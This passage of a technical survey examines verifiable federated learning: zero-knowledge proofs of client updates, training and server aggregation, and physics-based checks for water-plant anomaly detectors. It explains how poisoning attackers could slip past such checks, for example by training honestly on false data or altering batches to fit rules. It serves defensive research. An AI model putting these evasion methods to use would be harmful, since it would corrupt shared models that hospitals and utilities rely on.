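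With ordinary federated learning, the final model classified 49.4% of digits correctly when the policy was enforced and 33.1% when it was not. Both figures are low for MNIST, probably because each client trained on only six images per round. Even simple models usually exceed 90% on this dataset.

The continual-learning policy reduced forgetting but made it harder to learn new tasks. After the second of four tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by about 12 percentage points without the policy and hardly at all with it. By the end, average accuracy over all four tasks was almost the same, at 28.1% with the policy and 27.7% without. Accuracy on the newest task was 21.4% with the policy and 28.5% without.

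For personalised learning, the policy raised the average accuracy of the clients' own models from 83.7% to 90.5% but lowered the shared model's accuracy from 55.7% to 36.9%. George and colleagues expected this trade-off, since personalised learning aims to serve each client's own data, but the shared model's lower accuracy would matter to a new hospital that wanted to use it.

The attackers in these tests did nothing to evade the policies. A model that always predicts 0 has a high loss on a mixed set of digits, but an attacker could commit to a data set containing only zeros. The model would then have almost no loss and pass the policy for ordinary federated learning. The tests also didn't include a backdoor.

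George and colleagues say that PoCoFL makes a federation's rules verifiable but doesn't choose them, and that it isn't a robust aggregation method. An update that satisfies the policy counts even if it doesn't improve the model. A proof also doesn't show that the committed data are genuine or representative. George and colleagues suggest that clients register commitments to their data when they join, so that later proofs have to refer to the same data. An attacker could still register a set of zeros at the start.

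### What the PoCoFL proofs cost

The researchers measured the proofs separately on a cloud server with 32 virtual processors and about 248 GiB of memory. They used five clients, and each proof in the first three versions covered only two to four images.

| Version | Rule the client proves | Update hidden | Time to generate proof | Size of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Maximum loss | No | 80 s | 42 KB |
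| Continual | Limited change to important parameters | No | 542 s | 2.2 MB |
| Personalised | Nearly optimal personal model | No | 640 s | 2.2 MB |
| Encrypted | Limits on size | Yes | 2.5 s | 0.2 MB |

The server checked each of the first three proofs in less than 4 seconds. The encrypted version is much faster because it uses Bulletproofs and related methods instead of a general circuit.

These are prototypes, and the small test batches affect security as well as speed. A loss measured on four images is a poor measure of a model's quality, and a client can easily find four that give the result it wants. Hospitals would want to test models on hundreds of scans, each much larger than MNIST's 28 × 28 pixels. George and colleagues expect savings from removing repeated inputs and reusing commitments, but the prototypes would need an enormous improvement to run on a phone.

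### Rules about the training data

A rule can also exclude false data directly if the data must obey known laws. Nijsse and colleagues apply this idea to water plants that jointly train a detector for cyberattacks. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when its reconstruction is poor. A malicious plant can include readings from a real attack in its training data so that the detector learns to treat that attack as normal.

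The rules come from the physics of the plant. One type says that a running pump should produce roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump none. The other type says that the level of a tank should change according to the water flowing in and out:

$$r = \Delta L - \Big(\sum_j a_j F_j + c\Big)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in level over five seconds, the $F_j$ are the measured flows, and the $a_j$ and $c$ are constants fitted to attack-free records. The result $r$ should be close to zero. For example, 36 cubic metres per hour flowing into a tank with a base of 10 square metres should raise the level by 5 millimetres in five seconds. If the recorded level stays the same, either the flow reading or the level reading is false.

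Sensors are noisy, so each rule has a tolerance of 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of $|r|$ in clean data. The server accepts a client's training batch if at most 1% of its rows violate any rule.

In tests on data from two physical testbeds and a simulated city network, the rules rejected none of the 25 honest clients' data sets. On one testbed and the simulation, they rejected every fabricated batch that broke the relations between sensors. On the other testbed, which lacked reliable tank balances, 23.5% of batches with falsified flows passed. The rules can also miss real attacks. On the water-treatment testbed, five rules covered 12 of 35 recorded attacks. Nine rules covered 20, but the researchers chose them by loosening the selection criteria after seeing that the first set had missed a ten-hour attack.

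### An attacker who knows the physics

Nijsse and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows all the rules and tolerances. The attacker starts with a poisoned batch and looks for the smallest changes to the sensor readings that satisfy the rules. They ran the experiment 20 times with nine rules and a federation of ten clients, three of them malicious. They counted only the runs in which poisoning had reduced recall on the targeted attacks by at least one percentage point.

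Sixty-three percent of the altered batches passed, but the alterations weakened the poison because they distorted the attack that the detector was supposed to learn. Across five aggregation methods, the alterations alone removed 55% of the damage, and rejecting the remaining bad batches raised this to 78% (95% confidence interval: 57 to 97%). With only five rules, rejecting batches had no significant effect beyond that of the alterations.

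The attacker in this test made the smallest changes that would pass, but did not try to preserve as much of the poison as possible. A more capable attacker could do both, and Nijsse and colleagues do not establish how much damage that would cause.

### Proving the physics without showing the data

Plant operators don't want to share their sensor records, so Nijsse and colleagues built a prototype proof. The client commits to 1,024 rows of data, and the server then picks 32 at random. A Groth16 proof shows that at most one of the 32 violates a rule. Generating the proof took 12 seconds and 3.8 GB of memory on an Apple M3 Pro laptop processor, and checking it took 0.29 seconds. In simulated draws, honest batches passed 98.5% of the time, and the server detected unaltered replays of attacks 99.8% of the time.

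The sampled test is looser than the 1% rule used in the learning experiments. If 5% of the rows violate a rule, the chance that at most one of 32 random rows does so is

$$0.95^{32} + 32 \cdot 0.05 \cdot 0.95^{31} \approx 0.52$$

So a batch with five times the permitted share of violations would pass about half the time. The measured reduction in damage therefore doesn't carry over directly to a system that uses these proofs. Checking more rows would narrow the gap, but proving time would grow roughly in proportion.

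A bigger problem is that the proof doesn't connect the update to the checked data. A malicious plant can commit to genuine records, prove that they obey the rules, and train on something else. Nijsse and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover this case, and suggest robust aggregation as a stopgap. In their tests, targeted attacks reduced recall by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points with FLTrust, the rule that ByzSFL uses, and by 6.0 to 8.6 points with plain averaging.

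Adding PoCoFL's loss rule would create some connection between the update and the committed records, because the client would have to show that its updated model works well on them. But the plant could train on those records and the attack data together, and the model would then perform well on the genuine records and still fail to detect the attack. To rule this out, the client has to prove that it computed the update using only the committed records. Nijsse and colleagues name two possible ways to prove this: a full training proof, or random audits in which a client reveals its batch and someone repeats the training.

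## Proving that honest training produced the update

In a training proof, the client proves that it started from the current global model, ran the agreed training procedure on the records it had committed to, and obtained exactly the update it sent. The circuit has to contain every step of the training, not only a test of the result.

### The full relation

Let $T(w, D; \rho)$ be the model that the agreed rule produces from the model $w$ and the data $D$. The rule fixes the loss, the step size, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the rounding. The random seed $\rho$ determines which examples go into which batch. In round $t$, the rule, the seed, the global model $w_t$, the data commitment $d$ and the update commitment $c$ are public. The client proves that it knows data $D$, an update $u$ and random numbers $r$ and $s$ such that

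$$d = \mathrm{Com}(D; r), \qquad u = T(w_t, D; \rho) - w_t, \qquad c = \mathrm{Com}(u; s)$$

The equation for $d$ prevents the client from inventing new data for every round, and the equation for $c$ prevents it from proving something about one update and adding a different one to the sum. If the server weights clients by their number of examples $n$, the client commits to $nu$ instead of $u$ and also proves that $D$ contains $n$ examples.

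A circuit can omit the middle equation and still look like a training proof. *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting in which client and server each run part of one network. Its circuit checks that $W' = W + KU$, where $W$ and $W'$ are the old and new parameters, $K$ is a public weight and $U$ is private. The circuit does not compute $U$ from data, so with $K = 1$, client C can set $U$ = (60, −60) and still satisfy the equation. The paper nevertheless claims that the proofs guarantee honest forward and backward calculations.

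### One training step in whole numbers

If a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$ for the input $x$, and the target is $y$, the squared error is $(wx - y)^2$ and its gradient is $2(wx - y)x$. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is $w - 0.1\,(wx - y)\,x$. For $w$ = 0.53, $x$ = 1.73 and $y$ = 2, the new weight is about 0.717.

The circuit needs whole numbers, so the client multiplies every value by 100. The product of two scaled values is then 100 times too large, so the client must divide it by 100 and round down.

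1. The prediction is 53 · 173 = 9,169 = 100 · **91** + 69.
2. The error is 91 − 200 = −109.
3. Half the gradient is −109 · 173 = −18,857 = 100 · (**−189**) + 43.
4. The step is −189 · 10 = −1,890 = 100 · (**−19**) + 10.
5. The new weight is 53 + 19 = 72, which stands for 0.72.

A circuit made of additions and multiplications cannot round, so the client supplies each quotient and remainder as a secret input, and the circuit checks that they satisfy the equation. Each remainder also needs a range check. Otherwise, C could claim in step 4 that the quotient is 6,000 and the remainder −601,890, which would satisfy the equation and lower the weight by 60. The quotients need range checks too, because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo the prime 10,007, a prediction of 91 with remainder 69 satisfies the equation in step 1, and so does a prediction of 5,795 with remainder 68.

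One step on one example takes three multiplications and six range checks. Multiplying by a public constant, like the 10 in step 4, adds almost no work in most proof systems, which leaves two multiplications of secret numbers. The range checks take far more work. If each remainder has 7 binary digits, each quotient has 20, and checking a digit takes one multiplication, the six checks take 81 multiplications.

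Designers can reduce this work by rounding less often. If the client waits until the end of the step to round, it first gets (9,169 − 20,000) · 173 · 10 = −18,737,630. Dividing this by a million and rounding gives −19 again, with one remainder instead of three. Some newer proof systems also support lookups, which let the prover show that a number is in a public table, such as the numbers from 0 to 99, without splitting it into digits.

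### How the work grows

A linear model with $P$ weights takes $P$ multiplications per example for the prediction and $P$ for the gradient. A network with several layers also has to pass the error back from each layer to the one before it, which takes roughly another $P$. With $n$ examples and $E$ passes over them, a fully connected network needs about

$$3 \cdot P \cdot n \cdot E$$

multiplications. The range checks come on top. The ReLU function, for instance, has to know whether its input is positive, so it needs a check for every neuron and every example.

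A size proof handles each of the $P$ parameters only a few times, so a training proof covers on the order of $3nE$ times as many multiplications, regardless of model size. For a client with $n = 600$ images and $E = 5$ passes, this factor is 9,000. It is even larger for convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, because they apply each weight at many positions in the image.

### Committing to the data before training

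The client has to register its data commitment before it sees the global model it will train. Otherwise, it could choose the update it wants and then invent data to produce it, as C did earlier with its single example. Early registration suits a hospital's archive better than a phone keyboard, where new text arrives every day. Each new registration gives the client another chance to choose its data, so the operator would have to limit how often clients may register.

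A Merkle tree is a convenient commitment for this purpose. The client hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show that the third of four records belongs to the tree, the client reveals the hash of the fourth record and the joint hash of the first two. Anyone who holds the third record can then recompute the root. For a million records, the client needs to reveal only 20 hashes.

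VPFL commits to each hospital's data with a Merkle tree. A patient could ask a participating hospital for a proof that the tree includes their record, and a signature attesting that the hospital committed to the record before training began. Rizzini and colleagues report that generating the inclusion proof takes 26 milliseconds and checking it takes 39. VPFL doesn't connect the tree to the update, but a training proof could do so by checking each record's path to the root inside the circuit. For a million records, this would add at most 20 hashes per record.

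### Batches, rounding and the final sum

A client that chooses its own batches can steer the model even if its data is registered. Suppose the weight is 0 and a client has four examples with input 1, two with target 3 and two with target −3. Training on all four leaves the weight unchanged, but training on a batch of the two 3s raises it to 0.3. The client could pick that batch every round and push the weight upwards with genuine data and a valid proof. A random pair would contain both 3s only one time in six. The server should therefore announce a random number after registration, so that everyone can derive the seed for batch selection by hashing that number with the round number and the client's identity.

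Some federations require clients to add random noise to their updates for privacy. The server must not know the seed for this noise, or it could subtract the noise. But a client that chose the noise freely could add any values it liked, as Rizzini and colleagues point out. One remedy they cite is for the client to commit to a secret seed beforehand. Mixing in a random number from the server would stop the client from searching for a seed that produces the noise it wants.

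The client's rounding must also match the circuit's. Training software normally uses floating-point numbers, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order each time, which can change the last digits. A proof of exact equality fails if any digit differs, so the client must either train in the circuit's whole-number arithmetic or repeat the calculation that way afterwards. The training rule must specify the scale, when to round and in which direction, or the client could choose whichever rounding suits it.

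Finally, secure aggregation needs commitments to client updates that can be added together, such as Pedersen commitments. Proofs about these commitments are slow in general-purpose circuits, as the RoFL comparison with Groth16 showed, so a training proof would more likely use its own kind of commitment, with a separate proof that both commitments contain the same update.

### zkPPFL: a proof for every step

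*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents zkPPFL, the earliest system Rizzini and colleagues know of that aimed to verify both training and aggregation. zkPPFL divides training into identical pieces, each of which takes the parameters before a step and returns those after it. The server compiles one piece into a Groth16 circuit, which the clients use for every step.

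The verifier would normally see the parameters passed between pieces. To hide them, the client adds a random number to each parameter and adjusts the verification key so that the random numbers cancel out in the check. Schnorr-style proofs show that the adjustment is valid and that each piece starts from the parameters the previous piece ended with.

Xing and colleagues tested two tiny models on a machine with 4 GiB of memory. One was a network that classifies irises, trained for 1,200 passes over 75 flowers. Its training is divided into one piece per flower per pass, so a client has to generate 90,000 proofs at 90 seconds each, which takes about 94 days. Checking them takes the server another 27 days. Without this division, the setup alone would have needed at least 30 TiB of memory and nearly 1,000 days. The other model learned to predict house prices from 90 examples. It needed 500 proofs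 at 50 seconds each, or about seven hours.

The abstract gives a running time of about a minute or less "in parallel execution". That is roughly the time for a single proof, so a client would need a separate machine for each piece, and the iris proofs would still take a minute and a half. Larger pieces reduce the total time slightly, to about 6.1 hours for the house-price proofs with ten passes per piece, but the client then has fewer pieces to distribute among machines.

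The proofs also establish less than the full training relation. The data are a private input to each piece, and the paper describes nothing that ties them to an earlier commitment or to the data in the other pieces. A client could therefore make up a different flower record for each of its 90,000 steps. Xing and colleagues mainly want to stop lazy clients from submitting random parameters to collect a reward, and for that purpose it is enough to prove that a client trained on "some local data".

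Another weakness is that zkPPFL only approximates the activation function. The iris network uses the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Circuits can't compute exponentials directly, so zkPPFL replaces $e^{-x}$ with a polynomial of degree five. For $x$ = 1 the approximated sigmoid is 0.7317 instead of 0.7311, but for $x$ = 3 it is 2.86 instead of 0.95. The iris classifier still reached 96% accuracy, the same as with ordinary arithmetic. A network with larger intermediate values could fail to learn even though every proof is valid.

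The link to the final sum has a more serious flaw, because anyone who reads the values it makes clients publish could recover each client's model. Each client publishes $g^a$ for every scaled parameter $a$ of its trained model, without the factor $h^r$ that hides the value in a Pedersen commitment. After scaling by ten million, a parameter between −100 and 100 is one of two billion whole numbers. The square-root methods that RoFL's server uses to decode a total would find it in about 45,000 steps. The paper's privacy argument doesn't cover the published values, and replacing them with Pedersen commitments would fix the flaw.

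### Federify: a model that needs no repeated steps

Federify avoids most of the proving work by using a simpler model, Gaussian naive Bayes, which stores the average and variance of each feature for each class. To train it, a client only has to count its records and add up the values and their squares. If two ill patients have temperatures of 38 and 40 degrees, the count is 2, the sum is 78 and the sum of squares is 3,044. The average is 39 and the variance is 3,044/2 − 39² = 1. With $n$ records and $f$ features, this takes $nf$ squarings and a single pass over the data. Counts and sums from different clients can be added together, which suits encrypted aggregation.

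In Federify, each client encrypts its update and gives a Groth16 proof that it trained and encrypted correctly. A contract on the Ethereum blockchain checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted updates. Several key holders then decrypt only the total and prove that they did so correctly. Rizzini and colleagues list 22 KB of evidence per client and more than 900,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, for checking the training proof. Their comparison leaves out the data set, proving time and memory use for Federify, so it doesn't show whether a weak device could take part.

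### ZKSL: different features of the same records

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank might have their salaries, an insurer their claims, and a lending agency their loan repayment records. *ZKSL*, by Zheng, Wei and colleagues (NDSS 2026), applies training proofs to this setting.

1. Every feature holder runs its part of a shared network on its own data and sends the output, called an embedding, with a proof that it computed the embedding correctly.
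2. The party with the labels combines the embeddings, computes the error and updates its own part of the network. It sends each feature holder a gradient, again with a proof.
3. Each feature holder updates its part and proves that the change matches the gradient.

To save time, ZKSL gives each layer of the network its own circuit and generates the proofs for all layers in parallel. The verifier checks that the commitment to one layer's output equals the commitment to the next layer's input. ZKSL also avoids hashing inside the circuit. Its proof system, PLONK, arranges a computation in a table and commits to the columns anyway. ZKSL puts private data and parameters in separate columns, so the commitments to those columns also commit to the data and parameters.

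ZKSL also speeds up proofs for categories such as a customer's profession, which the network maps to a row of a large table. With 20,000 rows of nine numbers, the usual circuit needs 180,000 multiplications to select one row. ZKSL instead compresses every row with the same random vector. For example, the vector (3, 4) turns the row (2, 5) into 3 · 2 + 4 · 5 = 26, and the prover uses a lookup to show that 26 belongs to the row number it claims. A wrong row gives the same result with probability at most $1/p$. For 64 customers, this reduced the proving time from 38.9 to 2.6 seconds.

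The table compares the measurements with those of zkPPFL. The ZKSL times are for one training step on a single machine with 32 processor cores. The LeNet time covers a batch of two images, and the other two times probably do too.

| System | Model | Training data | Proving time | Memory of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPPFL | House prices | 90 examples | 50 s per pass, 500 passes | 4 GiB |
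| zkPPFL | Iris network | 75 examples | 90 s per example and pass, 1,200 passes | 4 GiB |
| ZKSL | LeNet, 62,000 parameters | MNIST digits | 12 s per step | 256 GB |
| ZKSL | AlexNet, 0.5 million parameters | CIFAR-10 photographs | 98 s per step | 256 GB |
| ZKSL | VGG11, 1.4 million parameters | CIFAR-10 photographs | 214 s per step | 256 GB |

Zheng and colleagues don't report how much of the memory the proofs used. Proving takes about six seconds per image for LeNet, so a client with 600 digit images would need about an hour to prove one pass over them. Proving one pass over all 50,000 training photographs with VGG11 would take about two months.

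Graphics cards make proof generation much faster. When two parties shared VGG11, the party with the photographs spent 0.2 seconds per step on training and 64 seconds on proofs. On a machine with eight graphics cards, the proofs took 7 seconds. The parties can also continue training while they generate proofs for earlier steps, and go back if a proof fails. In a test with LeNet on graphics cards, this reduced the time per round from 2.8 to 1.4 seconds.

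ZKSL's formal definition accepts a result if *some* data matching the commitment and *some* choice of randomness produce it, so the client can choose its randomness, including convenient batches if the rule draws them at random. In the protocol as listed, each party also makes a new commitment to its current batch every round, and no step ties that batch to data the party registered earlier. The parties exchange embeddings and gradients openly, and Zheng and colleagues rely on other safeguards to prevent leakage from these values and to ensure that the original data is authentic.

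### Larger networks and fine-tuning

General systems for proving neural-network training, such as Kaizen and zkDL, don't address the needs of federated clients. Rizzini and colleagues report that the best of these systems handle around ten million parameters and check a proof in less than a second. Generating the proof is the bottleneck. The researchers say that proving a training step takes roughly 100 times as much work as proving a prediction, and they cite reports of 6 to 22 minutes per step for medium-sized image networks.

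Fine-tuning an existing model offers a way to extend these proofs to larger models. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices beside each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. The client then commits to a much smaller update, but the proof still has to cover the calculation through the frozen weights, so the proving work doesn't fall by the same factor.

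*VeriLoRA* (2025) describes proofs for all of LoRA fine-tuning (the forward pass, backward pass and parameter updates) on language models with billions of parameters. These are the largest models in any system discussed here, about a thousand times larger than ZKSL's VGG11, the largest in a federated system. The paper's stated next goal is lighter proof systems with lower hardware requirements and shorter proving times. A federated version would also need registered data, assigned batches and update commitments that can be added together.

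Rizzini and colleagues describe another 2025 system for language models that partly achieves this. Its proofs refer to a Merkle commitment to the training data, check that the client meets quotas for how often it samples from each source, and include the round identifier at every step.

### Do training proofs stop poisoning?

The argument that proofs of training prevent poisoning is that a poisoned update does not result from honest training, so nobody can prove that it does. This is correct for an update that the attacker made up. Requiring a proof also excludes idle clients that return the old model or random numbers. Gupta (2026) goes further in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, stating that zero-knowledge proofs "completely neutralized" model poisoning. In that experiment, a tenth of 1,000 clients reversed and enlarged their gradients, and the server rejected all of them. But none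 of the attackers trained correctly on false data, which would have given them valid proofs.

In the one-weight model, suppose A and B each hold a record with input 1 and target 2, while C commits to a false record with input 1 and target −2. All three train by the rules in every round. The weight settles at the average of the targets, (2 + 2 − 2)/3, or about 0.67, instead of 2. Every proof is valid, so the proofs give the server no reason to suspect C. If C can register a target of −200, the weight settles at about −65. A rule that limits the permitted values would prevent this extreme case but would still allow the false target of −2.

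An attacker can also use the gradient-matching attack described at the beginning, with a malicious gradient as the target, to find data that produce a particular update, and then train on those data. Registering data before the round makes this much harder because the attacker doesn't yet know the model, and assigning batches makes it harder still. None of the systems above was tested against such an attack, so its strength against large networks is unknown.

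The RoFL experiments suggest how much a training proof adds once a norm bound is in place. Mislabelled data alone achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of crafted updates, so if crafted updates succeed half the time, mislabelled data would succeed at least 30% of the time. A training proof would stop the crafted updates but not the mislabelled data. It would also take much more computation than a size proof. Rizzini and colleagues list 3.9 seconds on a laptop for ACORN's size proof on a small digit recogniser, whereas the estimate above for proving one pass of LeNet over 600 digits is an hour on a 32-core workstation.

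On phones, the proof would also target the less likely attacker, one who takes over the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically poison the data on ten times as many devices as it could take over in this way. If the only goal is protection against poisoning, present evidence therefore favors a norm bound with careful control of registration, and the money saved would be better spent on checking where the data come from.

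### Audit, payment and provenance

Training proofs make more sense when it matters how the client trained. For example, a hospital may have promised a regulator that it clips every patient's contribution and adds the required noise. A training proof can show that it did, which a size proof can't, and the auditor doesn't have to see patient records or trust the hospital's software. It would also reveal honest mistakes, such as an outdated step size or a skipped pass over the data.

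To decide whether to pay a client, the server doesn't need a proof of every training step. The client can commit to its intermediate models, and the server can then choose a few steps for it to prove. A client that skipped half the steps would pass ten random checks only once in 1,024 attempts. For the iris classifier, proving ten steps takes 15 minutes, while proving all 90,000 takes 94 days. Random checks are nearly useless against poisoning, because an attacker may need only one false step. Ten checks would find one false step among the 90,000 about once in 9,000 attempts.

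Trusted hardware offers a similar shortcut. The survey describes a system by Li and colleagues in which the client uploads its encrypted training data and the server repeats randomly chosen parts of the training inside a protected processor. This took 21.4 seconds for VGG19, a much larger network than ZKSL's VGG11, but the client has to trust the hardware with its data. Either way, the client is paid for computation, whether or not its data is useful. A client could register worthless records, train on them honestly and collect the same fee as a hospital with rare, valuable records.

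**Provenance** means showing which data went into a model. If the training circuit checks every record against a Merkle root, a client can prove that it used only registered, licensed records. It can also prove that it left out a particular record, for example because a patient withdrew consent. To show that a record's hash $b$ differs from the excluded hash $x$, the client supplies a number $v$ with $(b - x)\,v = 1$ modulo the prime, which is impossible if the two are equal. The test misses a copy with one altered pixel, and leaving the record out doesn't remove what the global model learned from it in earlier rounds.

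To trace a finished model back to its data, an auditor needs proof of every step from one global model to the next. Client proofs cover the steps from each global model to the clients' updates. The server must still prove that it used those updates, and no others, to produce the next model.

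## Proving that the server combined the updates correctly

Client proofs do not restrict the server, which could still add client C's (60, −60) without a valid size proof, leave out client B, or announce a total unrelated to any update. It could also send A and B different models, for instance to extract their updates from the next total, as in the attack Bell and colleagues describe. An aggregation proof lets clients or auditors detect such cheating.

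### The server's three claims

Rizzini and colleagues define a public record for the server as well as for clients. The server's record contains the round's context, the list of admitted clients, a commitment or other reference to each of their updates, a reference to the combined result, and the new model. The server can make three claims about this record. The last three columns give the survey's figures.

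| Claim | Statement | Systems, out of 13 | Work grows with | Ease, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct admission | The server admitted exactly the updates that passed the agreed checks | 2 | Number of admitted clients | 4.5 |
| Correct aggregation | It applied the stated rule to exactly those updates to get the new model | 10 | Number of admitted clients × size of the model | 2 |
| Non-equivocation | It showed everyone the same result | 3 | Nothing (constant) | 5 |

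A server can add up five updates correctly even though it should have rejected the fifth, so a proof that the sum is correct does not show that the server was right to accept every update in it. A single proof covers both claims only if its circuit also repeats the checks on every client's evidence. Publishing the clients' proofs is usually simpler, because anyone can then repeat the checks.

Leaving a client out is harder to detect than letting one in. Client B can see that its commitment is missing from the record, but outsiders can't tell whether the server dropped B or B lost its connection. If clients themselves post their signed commitments to a public log, everyone knows after the deadline which updates the server had to consider. The log also helps with non-equivocation, because clients can refuse any model that doesn't match the logged entry.

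### zkFL: a SNARK for a plain sum

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, describe a server that proves with a SNARK that it added up the updates correctly.

1. Each client commits to every parameter $w_i$ of its update as $g^{w_i} h^{s_i}$, with a random number $s_i$, and signs the commitments. It sends the server the update, the random numbers, the commitments and the signature.
2. The server adds up the updates to get $w$ and multiplies the commitments together. It proves that it knows updates and random numbers that open the signed commitments, and that $w$ is the sum of those updates.
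3. The server sends $w$, the combined commitment and the proof to the clients. They check the proof before they continue training.

The server sees every update in plaintext, so zkFL does not stop it from reconstructing training data. Wang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

In a second version, the computers that maintain a blockchain check the proof for the clients. If it is valid, they store a hash of the combined commitment, and the next round's clients look it up before they train. Storing the hash on Ethereum takes 20,000 units of gas, while storing a one-megabyte model would take 625 million. But the clients have to wait until the entry is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin.

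The proofs are slow to generate and check, even though the statement they prove is simple. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, the server took 55 minutes to generate a proof, and checking it took about half as long. Clients also have to commit to every parameter, which took 10 to 20 minutes for ResNet18, a network less than half the size. The paper gives two different sizes for each client's ResNet50 commitments, 497 MB in one place and twice the size of the 491 MB update in another. At 32 bytes per commitment, the correct size would be about 750 MB.

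### What the SNARK adds

Clients can check a plain sum without a SNARK. In the earlier toy example with one commitment per update, A's commitment to (2, 1) was 6, B's commitment to (1, 2) was 2, and their product was 12 modulo 23. Suppose the server announces the total (3, 3) and the total randomness 8. Anyone can confirm the total by computing 2³ · 3³ · 4⁸, which is also 12 modulo 23. A false total of (4, 3) with the same randomness would give 1. In a group of realistic size, the server couldn't find other randomness to make the false total fit. The summed randomness reveals nothing about individual updates that the total doesn't already reveal. The method also works for a weighted average with public weights, because raising a commitment to a power multiplies its contents by that power.

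zkFL needs this check anyway. The total $w$ is a secret input to the proof, and the clients receive it separately. To confirm that it matches the combined commitment, they need the summed randomness, but the listed steps don't include sending it. As described, the server could prove the correct sum and then send everyone a different model. The hash on the blockchain doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the commitment. If the server did reveal the summed randomness, the clients could check the product of the commitments directly and the SNARK would be almost redundant.

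Even with the SNARK, clients must download the other clients' commitments, because these are public inputs to the proof. For 32 clients and ResNet50, the commitments total about 24 GB. With one compact commitment per client, as in ACORN, they would total one kilobyte.

zkFDL, by Ahmadi and Nourmohammadi, has a better reason to use a SNARK. According to Rizzini and colleagues, its public inputs include hashes of the updates instead of additive commitments. Multiplying hashes doesn't give the hash of a sum, so the server has to prove that the result belongs to the hashed updates. The hashes keep the public inputs short enough for a contract on Ethereum to check the Groth16 proof. This took 1.4 million units of gas for 10 clients and 1.8 million for 20, with a small network that recognises physical activities. In return, the circuit has to hash every update, and the server still needs to see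 the updates in order to generate the proof.

Additive commitments also work when the server can't see the updates. The servers in RoFL and ACORN already compare the masked total with the clients' commitments, and they could publish those values so that clients can repeat the comparison. VPFL, which uses commitments of this kind, took 1.3 seconds to prove the aggregation of 100 small digit recognisers and 0.7 seconds to check the proof. A federation can therefore hide the updates and still verify the total when it is a plain sum, but doing both is much harder if the server has to discard suspicious updates first.

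### Why medians and Krum are hard to prove

Robust aggregation depends on comparisons, and comparing hidden numbers requires a range proof, usually with a check for every binary digit. The proof has to process all the digits, rather than stopping at the first one that differs as an ordinary program can, because the stopping point would reveal something about the numbers.

To prove that 2 is the median of the hidden values 2, 1 and 60, the server has to show that one of the values is 2, that another is no larger and that the third is no smaller, without revealing which is which. That takes roughly one comparison per client for every parameter, or five million comparisons with 50 clients and 100,000 parameters.

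Krum compares whole updates. It scores each one by summing its squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates, where $n$ is the number of clients and up to $f$ of them are malicious, and outputs the update with the lowest score. For 50 clients, the server has to prove that it computed 1,225 distances correctly. Each distance takes one squaring per parameter, so a model with 100,000 parameters requires about 122 million squarings. The server also has to prove that it picked the nearest neighbours of every update and the lowest score.

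### Proving the filter but not its inputs

*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler filter and proves with Groth16 that the server ran it correctly. In its system, CustodianFL, the server first computes the cosine similarity of each client's model to the previous global model and to that client's previous model. If any similarity falls below a threshold, the server measures the distance of every client's model from the previous global model. It removes those whose distance exceeds the mean by more than a set number of standard deviations.

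A standard deviation involves a square root, which a circuit can't compute directly, so the server supplies a whole number $x$ as the root of $y$. The circuit then checks that $x^2 \le y$ and $(x+1)^2 \ge y$. For $y$ = 10, it accepts 3 because 9 ≤ 10 ≤ 16. The check takes two multiplications and two comparisons.

Generating a proof took 33 seconds for a small image classifier and 100 seconds for a larger one, and checking it took 3 milliseconds. But these proofs cover only the second-to-last layer. In the small classifier, that layer contains 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters, so an attacker could leave it unchanged and alter the rest. Han and colleagues recommend using all the parameters against attackers who know the defence. If proving time grew in proportion, the 33 seconds would become 83 minutes. Their version for such attackers also uses a variant of Krum, which would add more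 proving time.

The cutoff was set at only half a standard deviation above the mean, after tests in which 40% of clients were malicious. In a normal distribution, 31% of values lie above that cutoff, so if the first stage raises a false alarm, the second stage would remove almost a third of the honest clients.

The most serious gap is that nothing ties the proof's inputs to the models the clients sent. The server feeds the models into the circuit as secret values, and the design includes no client commitments to check them against. A dishonest server could invent ten models, run the filter on them correctly and give the clients a valid proof.

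### A filter designed for proofs

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap. Clients publish signed commitments to their updates on a log that nobody can alter, and the server has to prove that it combined those same updates correctly. The protocol is meant for organisations such as hospitals. It assumes that at most half the clients are malicious, but the server may cheat in any way. The server receives all the updates in the clear, so the proofs hide them only from the public and from other clients.

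Each client normalises its update $u_i$ to length 1, giving a vector $v_i$. It commits to every coordinate of $v_i$ and to the original length, and sends the server the openings. The server checks that $v_i$ has length 1. If a dishonest server might overlook a wrong length, clients can instead prove the length with range proofs.

**Similarity.** The server adds up the normalised updates $v_i$ to get $V$, then compares each $v_i$ with $V$. This takes one comparison per client, instead of one for every pair as in Krum. Anyone can multiply the commitments to get commitments to the coordinates of $V$. The server then proves the inner products $\langle V, v_i\rangle$ much as RoFL clients prove squares, by raising one commitment to the power hidden in another.

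**Threshold.** The server accepts client $i$ if the cosine similarity is at least $\tau$. Since $v_i$ has length 1, this means that

$$\langle V, v_i\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle V, v_i\rangle^2 \ge \tau^2\,\|V\|^2$$

which involves no division or square root. The next table applies the rule to the honest updates of A and B and to an update from C that just respects a length limit of 3. The normalised updates add up to about (2.05, 0.63), with squared length 4.6.

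| Client | Update | Normalised | Inner product with the sum | Squared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0.89, 0.45) | 2.12 | 4.48 | 0.99 |
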